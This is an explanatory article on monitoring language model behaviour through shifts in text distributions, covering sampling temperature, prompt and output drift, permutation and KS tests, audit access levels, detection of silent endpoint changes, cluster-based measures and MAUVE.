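# Monitoring and explaining language model behaviour through shifts in text distributions

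## What it means to monitor a language model's distribution

Monitoring a language model's distribution means comparing large samples of text to find out whether the model, or the stream of requests it receives, has changed. A language model can give many answers to the same prompt, some likely and some rare, so judging a single answer, as in ordinary quality checking, reveals little about how the model usually behaves. Companies that run chatbots use these comparisons to catch drops in quality. Researchers and auditors use them to check that a commercial service still runs the model they tested.

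### One answer is one draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A sampler then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the model computes scores for the next one. The number T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less adventurous. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent that has four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

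| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent denies the request less than once in a thousand draws, and at 2.0 it does so about once in thirteen. An engineer can therefore change the agent's behaviour a great deal with this one setting, without changing the model. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, remove unlikely tokens before the draw.

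Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written P(y|x). The output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible answers to a given prompt under fixed sampling settings. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, points out that generating an answer token by token gives an exact draw from this distribution. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of 20 tokens, so the distribution is too large to write out and a monitor has to estimate it from samples.

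Setting the temperature to zero makes the sampler always take the highest-scoring token. In theory this makes the answer repeatable, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still return varying answers. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities behind the first token of the reply kept fluctuating around an average. Some services also do not let users change the temperature. According to an error message a developer posted in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a GPT-5 model rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1.

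### Three things that can change

A working system also has a prompt distribution, π(x), which is the relative frequency of each prompt among those it receives. The product π(x)P(y|x) is the probability that a randomly chosen entry in the system's log consists of prompt x and answer y. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines its auditing problem over this joint distribution, which is also a good description of what a monitor tracks in general.

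Suppose a support assistant refused 20 of 1,000 requests last month and 40 of 1,000 this month. The refusal rate is the sum of π(x) × P(refusal|x) over all prompts x, so a change in either the mix of prompts, π(x), or the model's probability of refusing a given prompt, P(refusal|x), could have raised it.

A change in the prompts can change the assistant's overall refusal rate even if the assistant treats every individual request exactly as it did before. For example, if it refuses half of all requests for legal advice and 1% of everything else, its overall refusal rate goes from about 2% to about 4% when requests for legal advice grow from 2% to 6% of the traffic.

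Alternatively, the customers ask the same things and P has changed. The model's owner may have retrained it, but P also depends on the software around the model. Hydari and Iqbal list several sources of variation: the sampler, the serving hardware, the documents and instructions that the application adds to the prompt, the rules for interpreting the model's output, and the databases it consults. Whether a change is in P or in π can depend on what one counts as the prompt. If a faulty search index feeds the model the wrong documents, the application developer, who counts only the customer's message as the prompt, sees a change in P. The company serving the model sees a change in π, because the text it receives is different.

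In the remaining case, called concept drift, the correct answer changes but the system does not. Suppose a shop extends its refund period from 14 to 30 days. Customers ask about refunds as often as before, and the assistant still tells them 14. Neither π nor P has changed, so no comparison of prompts and answers can reveal the drift. Detecting it requires outside information about the correct answer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found only two that covered monitoring for concept drift.

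Here, P(y|x) is the probability of the model's own answer given the input, whereas in older work on classifiers P(Y|X) usually means the probability of the true label given the input. The use of "concept drift" also varies. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and true labels, including a change in the inputs alone.

An investigator can separate changes in P from changes in π by holding π fixed. Gao and colleagues draw the prompts for both samples from the same π, so any real difference between the samples must come from the answers. Investigators cannot control π in live logs, where a shift in π can even cancel out a shift in P and leave the refusal rate unchanged.

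### Is the difference real?

Even if nothing had changed, two months would rarely produce the same number of refusals. A two-sample test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. It compares the current texts with a reference sample, here last month's 1,000 requests. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution.

The permutation test is the most useful version for text because it makes few assumptions. If nothing changed between the months, the label "last month" or "this month" on a request is unrelated to whether the assistant refused it. So one can pool all 2,000 requests, including the 60 refusals, split them at random into two groups of 1,000, and record the gap in refusals between the groups. One then repeats the random split thousands of times. Most splits put close to 30 refusals in each group. A gap of 20 or more, in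 either direction, occurs in about 1.2% of them.

That fraction is the p-value. Writing S for the gap in the real data and S⁽ᵇ⁾ for the gap in shuffle b, out of B shuffles,

p = (number of shuffles with S⁽ᵇ⁾ ≥ S) / B

The procedure doesn't require S to be a count of refusals. Chauvin and colleagues use an average difference in token log probabilities, and *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies the same shuffling to similarity scores between answers. For text, deciding what to measure is harder than the arithmetic that follows.

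A p-value of 0.012 means that an unchanged system would produce a gap at least this large about 1.2% of the time. It is not the probability that nothing changed. The analyst chooses a threshold in advance, commonly 5%, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. The threshold sets the false alarm rate, so at 5%, roughly one test in twenty on an unchanged system will raise a false alarm.

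The opposite error is to miss a real change. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real change, and it depends heavily on sample size. If the true refusal rates are 2% and 4%, a test with 1,000 requests a month and a 5% threshold will detect the doubling roughly 70% of the time. With 100 requests a month, it has almost no chance of detecting it. Going from 2 refusals in 100 to 4 in 100 is also a doubling, but about 68% of shuffles produce a gap at least that big. A monitor that reports no change may therefore have too little data. Failing to find a difference is also not evidence that the distributions are identical, because the test detects only differences in what S measures. If an assistant refused as often as before but became rude when it did answer, the refusal test would not detect the change.

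With large samples, even a gap too small to matter can give a low p-value. At 100,000 requests a month, a rise from 2.0% to 2.2% gives a p-value of about 0.002, though the shop may not care about a change that small. The p-value measures how surprising a gap is under the null hypothesis, so an analyst needs to look at the size of the gap separately.

The shuffle also assumes that the requests are independent. If one customer sent the same forbidden request fifteen times, the test would count those as fifteen separate pieces of evidence, and the p-value would be too small.

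### From tables to free text

This approach comes from an earlier generation of machine learning, in which a typical model read a row of a table and predicted a category, such as whether a transaction was fraudulent or whether a customer would cancel. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about customers from socio-economic factors while the make-up of its customer base slowly changes. Engineers would keep a reference batch from a period when the model worked well, split incoming data into daily or weekly batches, and compare each batch with the reference column by column.

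People monitoring predictive models used drift in the inputs as a stand-in for worsening predictions, because the true outcomes often arrive late. A lender, for example, learns of a default months after granting the loan. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how unreliable this stand-in can be, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Recorded listening falls if customers lose interest, but also if a broken database join fills half the activity records with zeros. They used a standard method that estimates the model's current performance from the shift in its inputs, assuming that the population has changed. When customers' behaviour really had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01 on the F1 scale, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. When the join had failed, it was off by 0.16,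 which is worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that performance had not changed.

Monitoring language models presents this difficulty and others. In many applications, nobody ever records the true outcome, such as what the ideal reply to a customer's complaint would have been. The outputs are also open-ended, so they cannot be sorted into a short list of categories and counted. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring of older models relies mostly on statistical comparisons and fixed rules, while monitoring of generative systems tends to use another language model to grade the output. They also found little evidence about how well monitoring works in practice. Of 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live production.

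The other new difficulty is that the developer often does not control the model. A bank that trained its own fraud classifier knew when it had switched to a new one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers of hosted models update the weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the address that customers call stays the same. Ordinary software dependencies have version numbers, so a developer can choose whether to adopt an update.

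Such changes seem to happen fairly often. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider at one address) every hour for more than four months in 2025, and flagged 37 suspected changes. All but three involved models with publicly available weights, where users might expect more stability. They had no ground truth to check the detections against, so some may be wrong, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

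### Who can observe what

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, classify investigators by what they can access. They imagine a financial advisory firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, a malicious instruction hidden in a prompt, a model update, or weak controls on the assistant's tools.

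The model's provider has white-box access, meaning it can see the weights, the training data and the records of how it built the model. It can compare the old and new weights directly, and it knows when it shipped an update. It generally lacks the context of each application, so it may not know the firm's policies or whether an answer helped the client who received it.

The application developer, here the advisory firm, has grey-box access. It has the real prompts, the answers, its own instructions to the model, the document store and the logs of tool use, but it cannot inspect the model. It is therefore best placed to notice a change in π, and is usually the only party that can spot concept drift, because it knows when its own rules changed. If answers change while everything on its side stays fixed, it can infer that something happened at the provider's end, but it cannot tell what happened.

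An outside auditor or regulator typically has black-box access, meaning it can only send prompts and read the responses. Some services also return log probabilities, which carry far more information than the text alone. Chauvin and colleagues obtained log probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reported that outside evaluators often had only black-box access to leading systems, and that access remained at the developer's discretion.

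These are levels of access, not fixed roles, and an auditor can see much more if the provider allows it. Even so, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) concludes that "no single actor has complete visibility" into a complex system, since internal teams can miss behaviour that appears only in real use. A black-box auditor has an advantage over a developer reading live logs because it writes its own prompts, so it can send the same ones every week and attribute a lasting difference to P. However, those prompts may look nothing like what real users send, and the auditor will miss a change that affects only real users' requests.

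## Why text has no ready-made distribution

Whoever produced the refusal counts in the earlier example had decided to sort answers into refusals and everything else, to treat each request as one observation, and to compare this month with last month. The rows and columns of a table of customer records determine many of these choices in advance. Text has no rows or columns, so whoever builds a monitor has to make the choices, and two reasonable people can choose differently and reach opposite conclusions about the same system.

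### More possible answers than anyone could sample

The most direct comparison would count how often each exact answer appears in the two samples. That works for the faces of a die. For text, Gao and colleagues give the number of possible prompt-answer pairs as

m|V|ᴸ

where m is the number of prompts, |V| the size of the model's vocabulary and L the length of the answers in tokens. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Answers of 50 tokens, about a short paragraph, therefore allow 128,256⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵⁵ possibilities for each prompt, or about 6.3 × 10²⁵⁶ for a test with 25 prompts.

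This number overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of those sequences are gibberish that the model would almost never produce. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimate how many next tokens are realistic options at each step. They call this the branching factor:

B = exp(H/N)

N is the length of the answer and H is its entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's answers are. A model that chose evenly among B tokens at every step would be as unpredictable as the real model. Yang and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant typically reduces B by a factor of two to five, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 over the first few tokens.

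Even with a model this predictable, two samples can have no answers in common. If B were 1.2 at all 50 steps, the model would have about 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100 effective answers per prompt. Suppose an auditor draws ten answers to each of 25 prompts in March and ten more in April. That gives 100 March-April pairs per prompt and 2,500 in total, so the expected number of identical pairs is 2,500/9,100, or about 0.27. With B = 2, there are about 10¹⁵ effective answers, and the expected number is practically zero. This calculation assumes that the effective answers are equally likely. Real answers are not, so matches are somewhat more common, especially when answers are short. Exact matches would still be rare whether or not the model changed between March and April, so a test based on them would reveal very little.

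### What counts as a different answer

Exact matching also treats trivial rewordings as different answers. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. It named Zeus every time and varied only the phrasing, so exact matching would make its answers look diverse. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended requests, also describes models giving many near-duplicate answers when they answer the same request several times.

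Counting meanings instead is difficult because people do not agree on which differences in meaning matter. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers (ten PhD students, two industry scientists and one faculty member) who use language models for open-ended tasks such as story generation and synthetic data. The researchers often talked about the "distribution" or "diversity" of a model's outputs, but had no shared way of measuring either. Most of them judged by reading, which one called an "impression test". Another asked whether a model's stories about a boy and his pet were similar if the plots varied a great deal but the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido.

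Anyone designing a monitor has to answer that question. An update might give the boy and the dog a wide range of names but make every story end with the dog rescuing the boy from a river. A monitor that tracks names would then show diversity rising, while one that tracks plots would show it collapsing.

The interviewees did agree on wanting to know the typical output, how far outputs spread around it, where they diverge from one another, and what the outliers are, which were rare but mattered most for reliability and safety. These resemble the mean, variance and tails of a numerical distribution, except that each depends on first choosing which features of the text to look at. Some interviewees also wanted to hold the meaning steady while letting the style vary. The interviewees typically sampled five to ten outputs to get a feel for a prompt, but a failure that occurs once in 200 answers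 has only about a 5% chance of appearing in ten outputs.

Only thirteen people were interviewed, and they were recruited through one another's contacts, so the interviews cannot establish how common these views are. None of the interviews was with a team running a commercial monitor. The interviews do show that experienced users lack a shared unit. Reif and colleagues responded by building GROVE, a visualisation that merges many outputs into one graph and leaves the judgement to the viewer.

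Automatic measures disagree as well. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the same change to one model's sampling settings reduced the diversity of its answers by 11% on a measure based on embeddings, which are vectors that place texts of similar meaning close together. The reduction was 18% on a measure that counts distinct word sequences, and only 3% on one that uses a model trained to judge whether texts contradict each other.

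*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) proposes defining "different" separately for each kind of task. For some prompts, two responses differ if they reach different answers; for others, they differ if they use different problem-solving strategies, take different perspectives or have different key creative elements. This makes sense for a test set whose prompts someone has already sorted by task. For live traffic, a monitor would have to classify each prompt before comparing responses, and classification errors would carry over into the comparison.

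### No true distribution to check against

One of the researchers whom Reif and colleagues interviewed wanted a model's outputs to match those of actual people. That would require knowing how likely people are to produce each text, which nobody knows. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) compares a sentence about a pond in a park filled to the brim with Diet Coke with a meaningless string of half-words. Probably neither had ever been written before, so counting gives both a frequency of zero, but any English speaker would say that the first is far more likely. Collecting more text does not solve this, because sentences that are individually very rare make up a large share of what people say. LeBrun and colleagues expect new ones to keep turning up in samples many orders of magnitude larger than all existing training data.

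To get around the missing truth, they invented a language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a model of the GPT-2 type on 1.5 million sentences from the web and declared its output to be the language. They then trained other models on a million sequences drawn from it and scored each model on 500,000 new ones, using

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

where p_L is the true probability of sequence x in the invented language and p_M is the probability the trained model gives it. The errors were mostly negative, meaning that the models gave genuine sentences too little probability, and they were worst for the rarest sentences. Some of the missing probability had gone to ill-formed sequences. More training data reduced the problem without removing it. These models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the error may not carry over. On the other hand, the test was easier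 than real life, since the language came from the same type of model as most of those being tested.

In monitoring, the obvious substitute for the true distribution is another language model. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) points out that this substitution is circular. If the system under evaluation is itself the best available estimate of human language, it will be compared with itself and get a perfect score.

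For single words, researchers can at least estimate a distribution by asking many people to guess the next word. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used a collection of 55 English passages cut off at 2,687 points, with guesses from about 40 people at each point. They measured the distance between the distribution of people's guesses and that of a model's samples, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance was 0.64 for GPT-2, 0.61 for the much larger BLOOM, and 0.76 for the version of ChatGPT then available.

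Guesses from two halves of the same group of people were 0.42 apart. Part of that gap must be sampling noise, since each half contained only about 20 guesses per cut, so even this human baseline is imprecise. Ilia and Aziz also had to assume that everyone was drawing from one shared distribution, which they could not check. They avoided whole passages because exact word matching doesn't work for them, and someone would have to judge which continuations are acceptable.

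Later work narrowed the gap without removing these assumptions. In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) trained models on many people's guesses for each context instead of a single guess. The distance for Mistral-7B, a small assistant model, fell from 0.812 to 0.499, close to the 0.443 between two groups of people. The model got worse at factual questions with a single right answer, so human-like variety does not suit every product. They still assumed one human distribution, and say that extending the work to longer text may be "non-trivial".

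Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 human completions each. Larger models in the Pythia family fitted the human guesses better, but the best-fitting model, which is small by today's standards, gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that three quarters of people supplied. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), which used the same completions, found that agreement was worst for improbable words and suggests that having too few human answers may be part of the reason. That seems likely, because a word that one person in a thousand would give has about a 90% chance of never appearing among 100 answers.

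### Whose prompts?

A monitor also needs a prompt distribution, π. This could be a public benchmark, a sample of last month's traffic, or a guess at what next year's users will ask, and these can give different results. Suppose the support assistant refuses half of all requests for legal advice and 1% of everything else, and an update makes it refuse all requests for legal advice. The measured rise in its refusal rate depends on the share of prompts that ask for legal advice.

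| Prompts | Share asking for legal advice | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with no legal questions | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Last month's traffic | 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Next year's traffic, after the launch of a service for tenants | 20% | 10.8% | 20.8% |

The update has no effect on the benchmark, a modest effect on last month's customers and a serious one on next year's.

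In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024), Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues argue that the target population of prompts for language models is usually not well defined, because it depends on the application. They reweighted the prompts in four major benchmarks to represent different assumptions about that population. Scores changed by as much as 10%, and some models moved five places in a ranking of up to 14 models. There is no special reason to think the standard equal weights are right. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that their creators often took tasks from existing datasets without adjusting them to represent what the benchmark was supposed to measure.

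Even if people agree on the topics, π still depends on how the prompts are worded. *Brittlebench* (2026) made small changes to test prompts, such as adding typos, quotation marks or blank lines. A single such change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

The choice of prompts also affects tests for hidden model changes. In 2024 Gao and colleagues checked whether commercial endpoints gave the same distribution of answers as Meta's published Llama weights, using passages from Wikipedia, programming problems and general instructions. Testing only with Wikipedia would have cleared three endpoints that failed on other prompts. Fireworks' endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B failed on both programming and instructions, Groq's endpoint for the same model failed only on programming, and Amazon's endpoint for the older Llama 3 8B failed only on instructions. Gao and colleagues suggest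 that prompts requiring more knowledge may be more sensitive to changes such as compression of the weights. The length of the answers may also have mattered, since the Wikipedia test used 50 tokens and the others 250.

Even real traffic depends on the system under test. Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that users adapt to the responses they get. If an assistant starts answering tax questions badly, users may stop asking them, and the next month's log will contain fewer bad answers.

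### Compared with which period?

Using a sample from an earlier period as the reference treats the earlier behaviour as the right standard. But a company improving its product wants the behaviour to change. If its developers shorten the assistant's answers in May, any sufficiently sensitive comparison with April will raise an alarm, and will do so again in June and July until someone replaces the reference.

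Updating the reference automatically, so that each month becomes the standard for the next, creates the opposite problem. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a month and its refusal rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, from 2.0% to 3.2% over a year. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have only a 7% or 8% chance of detecting each monthly increase. Comparing each month with the first would almost certainly detect the rise by the end of the year, but it would also respond to every deliberate change and to seasonal differences, such as a December rush of questions about gifts.

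Teams can keep several reference samples, such as the launch month, the previous month and the latest approved release, to tell slow changes from sudden ones, but someone still has to decide which changes are acceptable. Xie adds that when a system enters a new regime, teams may need to suspend and rebuild statistical guarantees based on the old one. The monitor is then least reliable just after a major change, when the new reference sample is smallest.

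Sometimes there is no healthy period to use as a baseline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three models track quantities such as a budget or warehouse stock over 100-turn conversations, with a checkable answer at every turn. Given the full transcript, the models got about 60% of the answers right over the first five turns but only about 10% from turn 21 onwards, even in conversations whose questions never became harder. Most of the decline happened before a detector could establish a baseline. Comparing this month's conversations with last month's would not have helped, because accuracy would have fallen in the same way in both.

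Şenol exposed the failure with a different kind of reference, running the same conversations with a correct summary of the current state in place of the transcript. In the easy conversations, accuracy then stayed between 0.82 and 0.86 after turn 20. All three models are older or fairly small, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

### One token, one answer or one conversation

Monitors can count tokens, answers, whole conversations or complete runs of an agent (a system that takes a series of actions to finish a task). Xie argues for counting whole interactions, because each turn depends on what came before. An agent that deletes a file and then makes a backup may take the same steps as one that makes the backup first, so a monitor that counts individual steps cannot distinguish them.

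The choice of unit also determines how much evidence there is. Turns in one conversation share a user, a topic and often a mistake, so ten turns carry less information than ten separate conversations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a standard correction from survey research called the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1)

Here n̄ is the average number of observations per group, and ρ measures how similar observations in the same group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of observations by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

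In the earlier example, refusals rose from 20 to 40 in 1,000 requests, with a p-value of 0.012. Suppose each month's 1,000 requests had been 100 conversations of ten turns, with ρ = 0.3. The design effect is then 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, so each month provides as much information as about 270 independent requests, and the p-value rises to nearly 0.2, which no longer justifies an alarm. The permutation test can account for this correlation by shuffling whole conversations between the months instead of single requests.

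*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) estimates the dependence directly from the scores instead of assuming a value for ρ:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n the total number of scores, s_{i,c} the i-th score in group c and s̄ the average of all the scores. If scores in the same group tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are positive and the margin of error grows. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this method, and states that with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% test can raise false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. A company with fifteen long agent runs a week is in that range, even if the runs contain many thousands of steps.

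Larger units therefore fit the question better but supply fewer observations. Şenol calculated how large a drop in accuracy a monitor could detect if it averaged accuracy over 20 turns, from a baseline of 0.8. With a single conversation, the monitor would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 0.24 at a 5% false alarm rate. Pooling six conversations lowers the detectable drop to 0.10, and pooling 18 lowers it to 0.05. These figures assume that turns are independent, and positive dependence between turns would make the smallest detectable drop larger.

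### Asking a narrower question

A monitor can avoid most of these difficulties by starting with a clearly stated question, such as whether refusals to paying customers have become more common since the last release, and a representation of the text that keeps the information needed to answer it. It doesn't need the true distribution of English. Sorting answers into refusals and everything else reduces 10²⁵⁵ possible outcomes to two. The question specifies the population and the reference period, and the permutation test requires no model of language. Xie likewise recommends a score specific to the task rather than a universal one.

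Pimentel and colleagues found evidence that discarding information can even help. They studied MAUVE, a measure of how closely machine-written text resembles human text. In theory, MAUVE compares the probabilities of exact strings. Nobody can compute these, so in practice it turns each text into an embedding, groups similar embeddings into clusters, and compares how often human and machine texts fall into each cluster. They found that this procedure, supposedly an approximation, was the main reason for MAUVE's success. Every distance they tried agreed better with human ratings when applied to clusters than to strings.

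But a representation also hides changes in whatever it discards. When Pimentel and colleagues removed every "a", "an" and "the" from the texts, the cluster-based scores barely changed, although any reader would have noticed. The scores did change when the researchers shuffled the order of sentences. Monitoring based on these scores could therefore miss an update that damaged an assistant's grammar but left its reasoning in order.

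Comparisons that can detect any difference between two distributions, such as exact matching, avoid this choice but bring back the problem of size. Gao and colleagues note that exact matching will eventually find any difference with enough samples, but at realistic sample sizes it may find no duplicates to compare.

Knowing what to ask is harder, because a team can only write questions about failures it has thought of. In Şenol's experiment, a developer might reasonably have checked whether the model was becoming erratic by measuring how similar the text of its repeated replies was. For GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, that similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over the conversation, while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. The share of repeated answers that agreed with one another did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but only well after the model had lost most of its accuracy. Şenol suggests that a long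 conversation anchors a model's replies instead of making them erratic, so a model that is wrong about the budget or the stock can still reason coherently from that mistake.

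## Measuring the distance between two collections of text

To compare two samples of text, we first convert each text into a number, a category or a vector, then measure how far apart the two sets of results are. Differences lost in the conversion cannot be recovered by the measurement, so one monitor can detect a change that another misses, even with the same distance formula, if they convert the texts differently.

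### Length, language and refusals

The simplest monitors record one feature of each text, such as its length, its language or whether it is a refusal. For a numerical feature like length, the usual comparison is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. It takes the list of lengths from each sample and returns the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the share of reference texts no longer than x, and G(x) is the same share for the current texts. If 40% of April's answers and 55% of May's are no longer than 100 words, D is at least 0.15. With 1,000 answers in each month, D would exceed about 0.06 by chance only 5% of the time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies the test to the scores of a safety classifier, always comparing the latest scores with the same reference.

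For categories, many companies use the population stability index (PSI), which *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) describes as widely used in industry:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of category i in the reference sample and qᵢ is its current share. The index is zero when the shares are identical and has no upper limit. A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift, but this works badly for rare events. When the support assistant's refusal rate doubles from 2% to 4%, the index is only 0.014, even though the permutation test on 1,000 requests a month gave a p-value of 0.012. The index is infinite if a category is empty in only one of the two periods, so software usually adds a small constant to every count.

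These measures take little compute and are easy to explain, but they miss any change outside the chosen features. Checking features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. For example, if answers in Spanish became shorter and answers in English longer, the overall distribution of lengths could stay the same.

### Cluster shares

Embeddings let a monitor compare texts by meaning without a predefined list of features. Since at least 2023, engineers have done this by grouping the embeddings into clusters. A program embeds the reference texts and runs k-means, an algorithm that places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest one. The program then assigns the current texts to the same centres and compares the share of each sample that falls in each cluster.

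Suppose a shop's messages fall into three clusters, which turn out to contain delivery questions, account problems and cancellations. Their shares move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Then

PSI = (0.4 − 0.5) ln(0.4/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.3) ln(0.3/0.3) + (0.3 − 0.2) ln(0.3/0.2)
≈ 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 ≈ 0.063

If the algorithm had used two centres and put delivery questions and cancellations into one cluster about orders, both periods would have the proportions (0.7, 0.3), and the index would be zero even though cancellations had risen by half.

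An index of 0.063 counts as stable under the rule of thumb, but whether the shift can be distinguished from chance depends on the number of texts. For this shift, a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences in counts, gives a p-value of about two in ten million with 1,000 texts a month and 0.46 with 50.

Using more clusters makes merging less likely but adds noise. With 1,000 texts a month and no real change, the average index is about 0.004 for three clusters and about 0.1 for 50. A team that kept the 0.1 threshold after moving to 50 clusters would get alarms roughly every other month from an unchanged system.

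Cluster shares can reveal changes that averages hide. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) studied human code reviewers' comments, divided into ten successive groups. The average distance of the comments from the centre of the first group barely moved, from 0.677 to 0.686. The shares of eight clusters did change, with a p-value of 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, though the chi-squared test treats comments by the same reviewer as independent, which probably makes that figure too small. The change was clearest within individual reviewers. The average embedding of a reviewer's later comments was 0.444 away from the average for their earlier ones, compared with 0.330 when the researchers shuffled each reviewer's comments at random. The 342 reviewers drifted in different directions, so their changes largely cancelled out in the overall average.

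What the clusters represent depends on the texts used to build them. Pimentel and colleagues tested whether a text's cluster revealed its sentiment, author or topic. Clusters built from general web text revealed sentiment, but clusters revealed author and topic reasonably well only when built from collections in which author or topic was a main difference between the texts. A monitor with clusters built from last year's messages may therefore separate this year's topics poorly. For example, a message about an entirely new product still goes to the nearest old centre.

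### MAUVE and the dispute over why it works

MAUVE, the measure of how closely machine-written text resembles human text, also compares cluster shares. A monitor can use it with last month's answers in place of the human texts. The procedure pools the two samples, embeds every text, and runs k-means on the pool, usually with one cluster for every ten texts in a sample. This gives two lists of shares, P and Q. The next step mixes them in every proportion λ between 0 and 1,

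R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and measures how far P and Q each lie from the mixture with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖R) = Σᵢ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Rᵢ). Each λ gives a point on a curve:

( exp(−c·KL(P‖R_λ)), exp(−c·KL(Q‖R_λ)) )

The area under the curve is the MAUVE score, which runs from 0 for samples with nothing in common to 1 for samples with identical shares. If P comes from last month and Q from this month, KL(Q‖R) grows when new kinds of answer appear, and KL(P‖R) grows when old kinds disappear. *MAUVE* (2021), which introduced the measure, found that changing the scaling constant c alters the scores but not the ranking of systems.

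The scores are hard to interpret on their own. With c set to 5, a common choice, the shop's three clusters give a score of about 0.996, even though a tenth of all messages had moved from one topic to another. In *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022) recommend using MAUVE only to decide which of two samples is closer to a reference. They also had 214 crowd-workers judge how human-like text was from eight combinations of GPT-2 model and sampling method. MAUVE's rank correlation with these judgements was 0.857, against 0.810 for a measure based on perplexity, but with only eight combinations this gap is weak evidence that MAUVE matches human judgement better.

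Researchers disagree about why MAUVE tracks human judgement at all. Pimentel and colleagues, who credit the clusters, showed that

KL(strings) = KL(cluster shares) + KL(strings within clusters)

MAUVE omits the second term, so it can only understate the difference between two distributions of exact strings. The approximation was also poor in practice, as probabilities based on the clusters correlated negatively with the probabilities GPT-2 models assigned to their own texts. Yet older divergences, applied to the same clusters, matched human ratings about as well as MAUVE's own formula, or slightly better.

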